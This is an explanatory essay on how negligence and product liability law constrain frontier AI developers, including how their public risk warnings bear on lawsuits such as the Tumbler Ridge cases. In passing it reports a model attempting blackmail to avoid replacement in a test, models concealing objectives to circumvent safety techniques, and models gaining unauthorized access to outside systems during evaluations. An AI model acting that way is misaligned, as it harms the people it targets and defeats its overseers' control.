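# Negligence and product liability as constraints on frontier AI developers, and the dispute over trial lawyers

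## What must an injured person prove to win damages?

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury and collect money for it. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as careless driving, a botched operation, or selling a soda bottle that explodes in someone's hand. Since 2024, a growing number of Americans have sued AI companies under tort law, many of them alleging that a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide.

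The most important defendants are frontier developers, the handful of companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several warn publicly that their technology could do great harm, yet American law sets few rules they must meet before releasing a model. Tort suits are therefore an unusually large part of how the law constrains these companies. Some people want damages to be a main check on AI, along with the trial lawyers who sue for injured people, usually for a share of the proceeds. Others do not trust juries and fee-earning lawyers to oversee a technology that few of them understand.

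Tort law applies to frontier AI developers even without new legislation from Congress. Judges made most of this law case by case, and each state has its own version. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and this duty extends to anyone the activity foreseeably puts at risk, whether or not they are a customer. Legislatures can change these rules. Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, protects online services from many suits over what their users post, but Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, reports substantial doubt that this protection covers chatbots, because their words come from the company's own system.

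Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the tort that matters most here. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), it is also the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law. Whether the other kinds apply depends on questions the courts have yet to settle.

### The elements of negligence

By default, American law leaves people to bear their own misfortunes. To shift a loss onto someone else, the plaintiff (the person suing) must prove every element of a claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that each is more likely than not. Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, counts four elements for negligence: duty, breach, causation and injury. Lawyers commonly split causation into factual and legal cause, which makes five.

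Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot. A woman asks it how much of a common painkiller she can safely take in a day, and it gives a figure four times the safe limit. She takes that much and spends a month in hospital with liver damage. Before release, the company had skipped a check of the model's medical answers that its competitors routinely run.

The judge decides whether the company owed her a duty of care. She should be able to establish one easily, because a company whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes reasonable care to the people at risk, including someone asking about a dose. But judges make exceptions for whole categories of case. The notes to California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), list the factors judges there weigh, including how foreseeable the harm was, how closely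 it connects to the defendant's conduct, how much a duty would burden the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available. Courts are also reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crimes. Choi thinks some courts might accept that a company offering a free service worldwide owes no duty to a distant victim whom nobody could have had in mind at release.

The jury usually decides whether there was a breach, and most of the argument over an AI company's conduct would be about this question. The standard is objective. An unpaid hobbyist and a salaried expert who build the same sort of model must both know what a reasonably prudent AI modeler would know, as Choi puts it. Ignorance of a commonly used technique is no excuse, though developers don't have to adopt very recent research. In the painkiller case, the competitors' routine check is strong evidence against the company,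 because courts treat a failure to follow industry safety practice as a sign of carelessness. But a company that does what every rival does can still lose if the jury finds that the whole industry takes too little care.

Choi would soften that last rule for AI. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, and a doctor who follows a respectable minority school has taken due care even if most colleagues disapprove. Choi argues that this standard arguably suits AI development better than a single idea of reasonableness, because the field's methods are disputed and change fast. Obviously unacceptable practices would still count as negligent. The drawback is that a small group of competing companies would set the level of care by which courts judge them.

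To prove factual cause, an injured person must meet the "but for" test by showing that the injury would not have happened without the company's carelessness. The woman can easily show that she took the overdose because of the chatbot's answer, but the company may reply that the check it skipped would have missed this particular error. To answer that, she needs someone who can explain what the check covers and how the model behaves under it. Other victims may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, for example when a thief uses an AI system to help steal a bank password.

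The requirement of legal cause, or proximate cause, excludes liability for consequences that are too remote or that no reasonable person would have expected. The plaintiff can meet it by showing that harm of that general kind was foreseeable, even if the company could not have predicted the exact chain of events. A company's own published warnings may help prove foreseeability. Poisoning is a foreseeable result of bad dosage advice. The company would have a stronger defense if another firm had retrained the model and changed its behavior before the woman used it. Its defense would also be stronger if a malicious third party had tricked the chatbot into giving the answer, though courts have sometimes found such tampering foreseeable. Choi gives little weight to the argument that a model's unpredictable behavior breaks the chain of causation, because a developer that releases a volatile system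 without proper controls likely remains responsible for what the system does.

Last, the injured person must prove harm of a kind that negligence law recognizes. Liver damage qualifies, as do the resulting hospital bills and lost wages. If the woman had noticed the mistake and taken nothing, she would have no claim, however careless the company had been. The duty of care generally does not cover purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court held that a gas company owed no duty to guard against such losses, so local businesses could not recover the income they lost because of a long leak. Most courts also restrict claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

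These limits on recoverable harm leave a gap when an AI causes the injury. Ramakrishnan imagines a negligently built sales agent that defrauds a consumer, and a chatbot that draws a child into sexual conversation and causes her severe distress. A human who did either would be liable for a deliberate wrong. A model cannot be sued because it is not a legal person, and under established rules its developer owed no duty of care to prevent such financial or emotional injury, so the victim cannot recover damages from anyone. Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the duty to cover these cases.

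### How much care is reasonable?

"Reasonable care" is vague, and the best-known attempt to make it exact comes from the federal judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* In January 1944 the *Anna C*, a barge carrying flour, broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor while the crew of a tug were moving other vessels nearby. She drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her hull, and she sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody aboard knew she was leaking, because the bargee (the man employed to look after her) had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. Hand had to decide whether the bargee's absence made the barge's owner partly to blame for the loss. He wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable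 if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand thought it fair to require a man on board during working hours in a crowded wartime harbor, and the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

Economists later tightened the formula by applying it at the margin, to one precaution at a time. If a precaution lowers the chance of harm from p₀ to p₁, then leaving it out is negligent when

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L

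Suppose the chatbot company could have paid pharmacists $2 million to check the model's dosage answers. The check would have cut the chance of bad advice injuring enough users to cause $500 million of harm from 1% to 0.4%. That would have reduced expected harm by 0.6% of $500 million, or $3 million. Leaving out the check was negligent because it would have cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent.

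Suppose a second round of checking would cost another $2 million and lower the chance from 0.4% to 0.1%. This would prevent only $1.5 million of expected harm, so the company may reasonably decline. Someone who lumped the two rounds together would wrongly conclude that the company had to do both, because $4 million of checking prevents $4.5 million of expected harm.

When the potential harm is catastrophic, the expected savings from a precaution can far exceed its cost. In one of Ramakrishnan's illustrations, the most expensive of three safety programs costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $200 billion disaster from 0.5% to 0.1%. The expected saving is $800 million, so the formula would require the program.

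The burden B includes benefits forgone as well as money spent. A chatbot that refused every medical question would never give dangerous advice, but it would also deny good advice to many people, and their loss is part of the burden of that precaution. Ramakrishnan considers this a main reason to prefer negligence to stricter rules, because AI models produce large benefits that their makers are never paid for.

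The formula is less exact than it looks. Hand conceded in a later case that its quantities are often impossible to estimate, and no new AI model has a long accident record from which to calculate P. The formula also ignores who gains and who suffers. It counts a $499 loss to one person the same as a $1 loss to each of 499 people, and it would let a company impose either to save $500. Atiq, in *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (2026), rejects adding up harms across people and proposes a version of the formula without this step. Followers of Immanuel Kant object more fundamentally that nobody may impose a significant risk on others without consent, and the strictest of them consider the cost of avoiding the risk irrelevant.

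It is also unclear whether courts decide cases this way. Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, counted eleven opinions in which Hand mentioned the test during his five decades as a federal judge, and none in which he used it to resolve whether someone was negligent. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose *Restatements* summarize the common law, lists likelihood, severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors, but jurors seldom hear of them. Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, examined the standard instructions of forty-eight states and found a cost-benefit test only in Louisiana's, where it was optional. In California, the judge tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation (instruction 401, *Basic Standard of Care*) and gives them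 little further guidance.

In five experiments, Jaeger had 1,046 people read short negligence cases and judge the defendant. Each case stated in plain language the cost of the precaution and the probability and size of the harm. Participants were harsher when the precaution was worth its cost, as the formula predicts. But they were also harsher when the risk was larger, especially when harm was more probable, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. This pattern persisted even when Jaeger told them what a cost-benefit analysis recommended. They didn't hear from lawyers or deliberate, as real jurors would. But if real jurors think the same way, they might be more lenient than the formula implies toward a developer that ran a tiny chance of an enormous disaster, and harsher toward one that ran a high chance of modest injuries.

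### Liability without proof of carelessness

Two other doctrines can make a company pay even if the plaintiff has not shown that anyone was careless. One, product liability, covers harm from defective goods, and courts recognize three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a flaw that makes a particular item depart from the maker's own design, such as a cracked neck on one bottle in an otherwise sound batch. A design defect is a fault in the design of the whole product line. A warning defect is a failure to tell users about a danger they needed to know about.

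In the painkiller case, the closest thing to a manufacturing defect would be a copy of the model that gave wrong doses because it had become corrupted on one server. If every copy gives the same bad advice, the complaint is about design. If the company never told users to check doses with a pharmacist, the woman could add a claim about warnings. Ramakrishnan expects that most egregious behavior by AI models would count as a design defect, since the flaw affects the entire product line.

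The classification matters because product liability is strict only in part. A maker is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. For design defects, many courts weigh the product's risks against the cost of a safer alternative, which is close to the Hand formula. Other courts ask whether the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, and this consumer-expectations test can be strict in practice. The mix of tests varies by state.

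Product liability is also limited in scope. It is unsettled whether software counts as a product. Even if it does, product liability applies to goods that a company sells or distributes commercially. It would probably not cover harm from a model that the developer used only internally or that thieves stole, but negligence can cover both.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities is older and narrower. A company that stores explosives in a town, or a person who keeps a tiger, pays for the resulting injuries no matter how much care they took. To decide whether an activity qualifies, judges consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is to society, and whether it is common in the community. Van der Merwe and colleagues allow that frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since only a few firms do it and the risks may become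 unusually large, but they note that courts are slow to recognize new activities as abnormally dangerous.

An injured person who claims strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity faces two obstacles. Courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them, including gun makers. And under the latest *Restatement*, an activity in common usage cannot qualify, which will make the argument harder as more companies build models with dangerous abilities. Some scholars, including Gabriel Weil and Renee Henson, still want strict liability for advanced AI. Ramakrishnan replies that judges would struggle to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous. The ability to attack a power grid unaided presumably is, but it is less clear whether the ability to find weaknesses in complicated code, or in simple code, would count.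 On this argument, the only sensible way to draw the line is to ask how much risk each ability carries and what justifies releasing it, which is ordinary negligence analysis.

### What the winner receives

Compensatory damages cover the injured person's losses. For the woman with liver damage, they would include her hospital bills, lost wages, the cost of future treatment, and a sum for pain and suffering, which jurors have wide discretion to set. Courts can also award punitive damages to punish and deter conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness. Ramakrishnan suggests that these might well be warranted if a plaintiff proved that a developer knew of a highly significant danger in a model and released it anyway. States set their own conditions for punitive damages, and many cap the amount. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that the Constitution also limits punitive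 awards, which should rarely reach ten times the compensatory damages.

### How a case proceeds, and who pays for it

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff describes what happened and makes legal claims based on it. The company usually responds first with a motion to dismiss. The judge then takes the alleged facts as true and decides only whether they would entitle the plaintiff to anything. A company that believes it owed no duty, or that a statute protects it, tries to win at this stage, before handing over any documents. Ramakrishnan thinks judges should perhaps dismiss weak claims freely, so that fear of litigation does not lead developers to withhold useful abilities.

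If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses under oath. An AI company may have to hand over test results, launch schedules and messages in which employees argued about whether a model was ready. Discovery is slow and expensive, and it is often the first time anyone outside the company sees such material. Afterwards, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

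Few cases reach a jury. The great majority of viable claims settle, which means the company pays an agreed sum and the plaintiff drops the suit. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son. A federal court in Florida let her negligence claim proceed in 2025, and in January 2026 the parties were reported to have agreed to settle. Settlements get money to victims sooner, but they produce no ruling on what reasonable care requires, so the law on AI develops slowly. A claim that goes to judgment can take several years, and sometimes decades. At trial, an American jury normally decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, whereas in England a judge sitting alone decides nearly all such cases.

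Most injured people could not pay for any of this. In the United States each side normally bears its own legal costs, even if it wins. A plaintiff's lawyer in an injury case usually works for a contingency fee, which is a share of whatever the client recovers, commonly about a third, and nothing if the case fails. The lawyer typically also advances the cost of experts and document review. Critics say this arrangement encourages too many lawsuits. It does affect which ones get filed, because the lawyer is in effect investing in the claim. Suppose the painkiller case would bring $300,000 if it succeeded and has an even chance of success. A one-third fee is then worth $50,000 on average, and if proving how the model came to give that answer requires $200,000 of expert work, no sensible lawyer will take the case. A hundred clients with similar injuries, whose cases depend on the same documents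 and experts, would bring an average of $5 million in fees for about the same expense.

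## Does warning of a danger make a developer liable for it?

To show that a company knew of a danger, plaintiffs usually have to search its files. Frontier developers have announced the dangers themselves. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, argue that no industry has ever documented its own foreseeable risks so loudly. They imagine a plaintiff's lawyer reading a jury the warnings of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. That lawyer's argument would go roughly like this:

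1. The company said its technology was dangerous.
2. So it knew of the danger, and the harm was foreseeable.
3. It built and released the technology anyway.
4. So it was careless, or worse, it consciously disregarded other people's safety and should pay punitive damages.

Nobody disputes that the companies issued warnings and released their models. But a warning about one danger doesn't show that the company foresaw a different one. And a company that did foresee an injury may still have taken reasonable care in releasing its model.

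### What the companies have said

Some of the best-known warnings are older than the companies. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog essay that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. The same year he said that AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now develops frontier models, compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has written about the need to keep control over superintelligence so that it doesn't endanger people. All these remarks appear in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, in which four advocacy groups asked a California court in November 2026 to stop the companies. The groups chose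 remarks that support their case, so the selection is not a fair sample of the speakers' views.

Amodei estimates the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September 2026 he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*).

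In 2025, Google DeepMind published a 145-page paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Its researchers thought that AI at least as capable as people at most mental work could plausibly arrive by 2030, and they counted the permanent destruction of humanity among the severe harms it might cause. Most of the paper proposes ways to prevent misuse and to keep models from acting against their developers' intentions. In a lawsuit, the plaintiff would want the jury to see the warning as evidence that the company foresaw the danger, and the company would want the jury to see the proposals as evidence that it took care.

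System cards, the safety reports that developers publish alongside new models, are more concrete. OpenAI noted in the card for GPT-4o (2024) that some early testers had talked to the model as if forming a bond with it, and warned that users might come to rely on it emotionally. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes a contrived test in which the model learned that the engineer about to replace it was having an affair. In one version, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs.

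The most formal warnings appear in Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public. American law requires a company to tell investors about the main risks before such a sale. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 and amended in November, describes these risks in more than ninety pages. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its models had become better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company also conceded that its models' abilities might advance faster than it could develop matching safety measures.

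Anthropic wrote that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Econofact reports that insurers lack the data to predict AI losses, and that in 2025 OpenAI reportedly could not buy enough insurance to cover its possible litigation costs. In a negligence suit, Anthropic's statement would bear on the gravity of the harm, which is the L in Learned Hand's formula. The company would probably object, because a federal rule of evidence forbids using the presence or absence of liability insurance to prove negligence. A judge might still admit the statement, but only to show how large a loss the company thought possible.

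In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down a good deal. The filing may also overstate some risks, because shareholders can sue over an important risk that a company left out, which gives its lawyers reason to list even remote ones. A statement that something "could" or "may" happen therefore shows that Anthropic had thought about a danger, but not that it considered the danger likely.

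### Can a jury hear the warnings?

Courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. A party's own statements are a major exception. Rule 801(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a plaintiff use a company's statements against it, including statements by anyone it authorized to speak and statements its employees made about matters within their jobs while they still worked there. The statement need not have been damaging when it was made. Anthropic's share-offering filing easily qualifies, as does most of what Amodei has said about AI risk as chief executive.

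Altman's remarks from early 2015 are harder to use against OpenAI because the company did not yet exist, so he could not have been speaking as its employee. They are admissible against Altman himself, whom some plaintiffs have also sued. A lawyer might also be able to use them in a case against OpenAI by offering them only to show what its chief executive already believed when the company began. Musk did not speak for Anthropic, though his remarks may help show that the danger was common knowledge in the field.

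Using ordinary employees' warnings as evidence raises further difficulties. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* recounts that an Anthropic researcher quit with a warning that frontier labs were "gambling with our lives". If he said this after leaving, the employee rule doesn't cover it. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes two colleagues who stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another research lead, said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction. Both men study such risks as part of their work, so a federal court might well admit both statements. Anthropic could cite Marks's disclaimer, but the federal test is whether the subject falls within the speaker's job.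 California's state courts apply a narrower rule that requires the speaker to have had authority to speak for the company.

The context of a damaging quotation can also help the defendant. Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence built by AI systems that improve their successors. Anthropic could insist that the jury hear these remarks too, and in a suit over a model already on sale, they might help the company more than the 10% figure hurt it.

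Federal judges can exclude even an otherwise admissible statement when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. In the painkiller case, a judge would have good reason to exclude Amodei's views on extinction, because they would have almost no bearing on the dosage advice and might frighten jurors into awarding more.

### Which harms did the companies foresee?

Foreseeability concerns the general kind of harm, so a plaintiff can start from the well-known categories of AI risk. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a guide by a defense lawyer at Hogan Lovells, lists misuse, false answers and excessive reliance on a model among the risks that plaintiffs can now call widely recognized.

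The warning still has to describe the kind of harm that occurred. "AI could kill everyone" is a forecast about future systems escaping human control, or about someone using AI to make a weapon. Liver damage from a bad answer about painkillers and a teenager's suicide are different kinds of harm. OpenAI's note about emotional reliance comes much closer to what the families in the suicide cases allege, although reliance on a chatbot is still far short of self-harm. Anthropic listed malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure in its filing as possible misuses of its models, so it would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen a phishing campaign run with Claude.

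Knowledge of a particular fault is stronger evidence than any forecast. Mills reports that Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one incident, the model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. But if another model broke into an outside organization's systems during a similar evaluation, Anthropic could hardly claim that the break-in was unforeseeable.

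A disclosure in October 2026 proves knowledge only from the day somebody at Anthropic learned of the incidents, and a plaintiff would need discovery to find out when that was. The disclosure can't prove what the company knew when it designed a test a year earlier.

The general warnings could still help a plaintiff. If terrorists used a frontier model to create a pandemic, foreseeability would be one of the easier things to prove, because Amodei described that kind of harm to the US Senate in 2023.

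### Why knowledge does not prove carelessness

VandeHei and Allen oversimplify when they write that product liability depends on two words, "foreseeable" and "knew", and their claim would be too simple for negligence as well. Car makers know that tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year, but they are not negligent merely for selling cars. The plaintiff must point to a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Under the Hand formula, a public warning is evidence about the probability and size of the harm, but not about what a precaution would have cost or how much safer it would have made people.

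The Hand formula can require very expensive precautions against a catastrophe, so a plaintiff who can name such a precaution and prove that it would have reduced the risk has a powerful case. That effect is hard to prove. If the proposed precaution is to delay a release, the company will answer that its rivals would have released something similar within weeks, so the delay would have changed the probability very little. The plaintiff may reply that each rival could make the same argument. An estimate of a 10% or 25% chance of doom does not help to settle this, because it concerns the whole future of AI rather than the effect of one company's decision.

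Jurors may be less strict about it. If they react to probability as the participants in Jaeger's experiments did, an executive's double-digit estimate might sway them even if the plaintiff gave a weak account of the missing precaution.

Experienced lawyers don't rely on that. *USA Trends and Developments* (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, 2026), written by BakerHostetler lawyers who defend companies against product claims, describes two imaginary trials. In one, people rely on the outputs of an AI system that the company could have designed to slow down, qualify its advice or pass the matter to a human. The plaintiffs' lawyer tells the jury that the company knew people would trust the system and chose speed over safety. In the other, an app has filters, rate limits and prompts that appear when a conversation looks dangerous, but the company has switched them off by default because they put new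 users off. The company's own measurements show that people use the app less when the safeguards are visible. After a vulnerable user comes to serious harm, jurors see these measurements next to a comparison of what the company shipped and what it could have shipped.

Ulmer and colleagues fear that jurors in such cases replace engineering judgment with hindsight. They may be right, though they have an interest in alarming their clients. But in both their stories, the plaintiffs can describe a safer design that the company could have built, and the accusation that "they knew" works because jurors have also heard about that design.

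For this reason, a company's promises may hurt it more than its warnings. Och points out that plaintiffs can recast a public commitment to best practice as a duty that the company imposed on itself and then failed to meet. A company that says "We test every model for dangerous medical advice before release" has already named the precaution, so the plaintiff has to prove only that the company skipped the test and that the test would have prevented the injury. If the company had said only that "AI may be catastrophic", the plaintiff would still have to work out what it should have done.

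### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A case looks different when the company knew about one particular person, as the suits over a mass shooting in Canada show. On February 10, 2026, eighteen-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at her home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. According to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI later confirmed that it had banned her ChatGPT account eight months before the shooting for discussing scenarios involving gun violence. She got around the ban by opening a second account.

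In April, victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting and their families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on claims including negligence and product liability. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reports a total of 37 claims after thirty more plaintiffs joined. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that a group of teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed complaints on September 2. British Columbia's government has also sued.

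The dispute is over what OpenAI's staff understood in June 2025, and the claims don't depend on forecasts about superintelligence. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack, that several employees recommended contacting the Canadian police, and that the company refused in order to protect its reputation. OpenAI told CBS News that it had considered alerting the police but had concluded that the account posed no credible risk of serious physical harm. The shooter's ChatGPT conversations may show which side is closer to the truth. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported on December 5 that a California judge had ordered their public release.

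OpenAI could have taken the obvious precaution of calling the police. A single call takes little effort, but a reasonable policy has to cover every account that looks equally alarming, and most of the people behind those accounts will be harmless. Suppose one such user in 10,000 would go on to commit a massacre, a police visit would prevent half of the massacres, and each massacre does $100 million of harm. Reporting an account then prevents $5,000 of harm on average, which may or may not justify the police time and the intrusion on harmless users, such as novelists researching a crime. If the messages were bad enough to make the chance one in 100, each report would prevent $500,000 of harm, and failing to report would be very hard to defend. Specific knowledge therefore helps to prove breach as well as foreseeability.

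The plaintiffs must also establish a duty. Courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crimes, so plaintiffs usually need to show a special relationship between the defendant and either the criminal or the victim. In the best-known example, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who has reason to think a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and ChatGPT's users don't ordinarily expect an employee to read their messages, but OpenAI's staff read enough of these messages to ban the account. The plaintiffs will also have to show that a call in June 2025 would have prevented a shooting in February 2026.

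The court might not decide any of these questions. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss in September. The company argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are, and that they raise questions of that province's law and public policy.

Altman has since said that he is deeply sorry the company did not alert law enforcement. Plaintiffs can put the apology before a jury as his own statement, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because almost anyone would regret the decision after eight deaths. The jury would have to decide whether the decision was reasonable when the staff knew only what the shooter had typed.

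### When does going ahead justify punishment?

In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, plaintiffs usually seek punitive damages by proving malice, which includes despicable conduct carried out with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's rights or safety. Courts there take this to mean that the defendant was aware of the probable dangerous consequences and deliberately failed to avoid them. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than more likely than not. When the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have committed or approved the misconduct. This is one reason British Columbia's suit matters. According to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*, the province alleges that OpenAI's leaders themselves rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police.

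The classic case is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a California appeal court decided in 1981. In 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a freeway, another car hit it from behind, and it caught fire. The driver, Lily Gray, died, and her passenger, thirteen-year-old Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision at about twenty miles an hour. Several fixes would have cost less than $10 a car. The jury saw a company document recommending that Ford save $20.9 million by putting off some fuel-tank improvements until 1976, and a former Ford executive testified that senior managers had approved production knowing of the weakness. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which the appeal court upheld.

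Ford's managers knew about a specific defect, had a cheap remedy and decided to wait. A lawyer who has only an AI company's public warnings can prove none of these things. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% is not admitting that the release of a particular model will probably hurt someone. To build a case like *Grimshaw*, a plaintiff would need the equivalent of the crash tests and the cost document, which might be a failed evaluation, a proposed fix and a senior manager's message to launch anyway.

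The tobacco litigation shows how concealing a danger can add to a company's liability. Smokers began suing cigarette companies in the 1950s, and for about four decades the companies paid them nothing. In a 1954 newspaper advertisement, the manufacturers said they believed their products were not injurious to health. Yet in 1963 the general counsel of one of them, Brown & Williamson, wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Thousands of Brown & Williamson's internal papers, including the 1963 memo, reached the press and researchers that year. In 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over twenty-five years.

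Before the papers came out, the companies had done well in court by arguing that everyone knew smoking was dangerous. Cigarette packets had carried a health warning since 1966, and jurors had little sympathy for people who read it and went on smoking. Blaming the smokers became much harder once the public could see that the manufacturers had lied to them.

AI companies have spoken publicly about the largest danger they believe in. A plaintiff can use those statements to prove that the companies knew of the danger in general terms, but can't accuse them of the kind of deceit that made jurors so angry at the tobacco companies. That could change if discovery showed that a company had warned of distant catastrophes while keeping quiet about a fault in the product it was selling.

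### How candor can help the defense

VandeHei and Allen say the companies will probably answer that they often spoke about the dangers and took pains to protect users. California law offers some support for this defense, at least against punitive damages. In 2015 a tree touched a Pacific Gas and Electric power line and started the Butte Fire, which killed two people and destroyed hundreds of homes. The company had long known that trees near its lines could start fires, and the plaintiffs argued that it had managed this danger badly. In 2018 a California appeal court ruled out punitive damages because the company ran an extensive program to inspect and trim trees. The court reasoned that flaws in the program might show negligence but did not show conscious disregard for safety.

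An AI developer that publishes its test results, pays outsiders to look for faults and delays a model that fails could make the same argument. Its warnings would then be part of the evidence that it took the danger seriously. Without the safety work, the warnings would not help it. A driver who tells passengers that the brakes are failing and keeps driving is being honest but not careful. VandeHei and Allen still expect company lawyers to push for less candor.

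A clear warning can also defeat a claim that the seller failed to warn users. If the painkiller chatbot had displayed a prominent notice that it often gets doses wrong and that users must check them with a pharmacist, the injured woman's claim about warnings would probably fail. A jury might also reduce her damages for ignoring the notice. But a warning has to be specific enough to act on and appear where users will see it. Users would not learn to check a dose from a statement that AI threatens civilization, and they don't look in a share prospectus before taking a pill. A warning also does not excuse a design that the company could reasonably have made safer.

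Warnings are least useful to people who never used the product. The children at Tumbler Ridge had no terms of service to read, and the owner of a hacked computer can't avoid the danger by choosing a different chatbot. For the same reason, the broadest warnings are the least useful as a defense. A developer that says its technology might kill everyone is mostly warning bystanders who can do nothing about it.

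### The answer in English law

English law starts out more favorable to developers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice, has published a statement on how the existing law of England and Wales applies to unintended harm caused by AI. The statement doesn't bind judges. *AI liability*, a summary of the statement by the law firm A&O Shearman, describes a system in which contracts settle most disputes and negligence covers much of the rest.

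The taskforce thinks the developer of a foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model that other companies adapt, is unlikely to owe a duty of care for harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. Such a model has so many uses that it may be hard to show that the developer should have foreseen a particular one. A company that builds a narrow tool on top of the model is more likely to owe a duty. For example, a company that sells software for reading medical scans may owe a duty to patients if it should have known that the software makes harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The taskforce even suggests that issuing updates to fix safety problems may make a company more likely to have taken on a duty. This seems to penalise diligence, but A&O Shearman's lawyers reply that failing to issue the updates would carry greater legal risks.

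Public warnings could also weaken the developer's position in England, because its argument depends heavily on the harm being unforeseeable. A developer that has published a list of likely misuses can't easily say it never thought of them. But foreseeability alone would not be enough to make the developer liable, because English courts are reluctant to recognize duties toward an indefinite class of people or to hold one person responsible for another's wrongdoing.

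They make an exception for a defendant who creates a source of danger that someone else then exploits. The taskforce considers it "not impossible" that this exception could apply to a developer that releases a model without suitable safeguards, knowing that people could misuse it to cause certain kinds of harm. It expects such cases to be rare, and thinks that the more general the model's uses, the more extreme the facts would have to be. It compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, which knows that some buyers will stab people and is not liable when they do.

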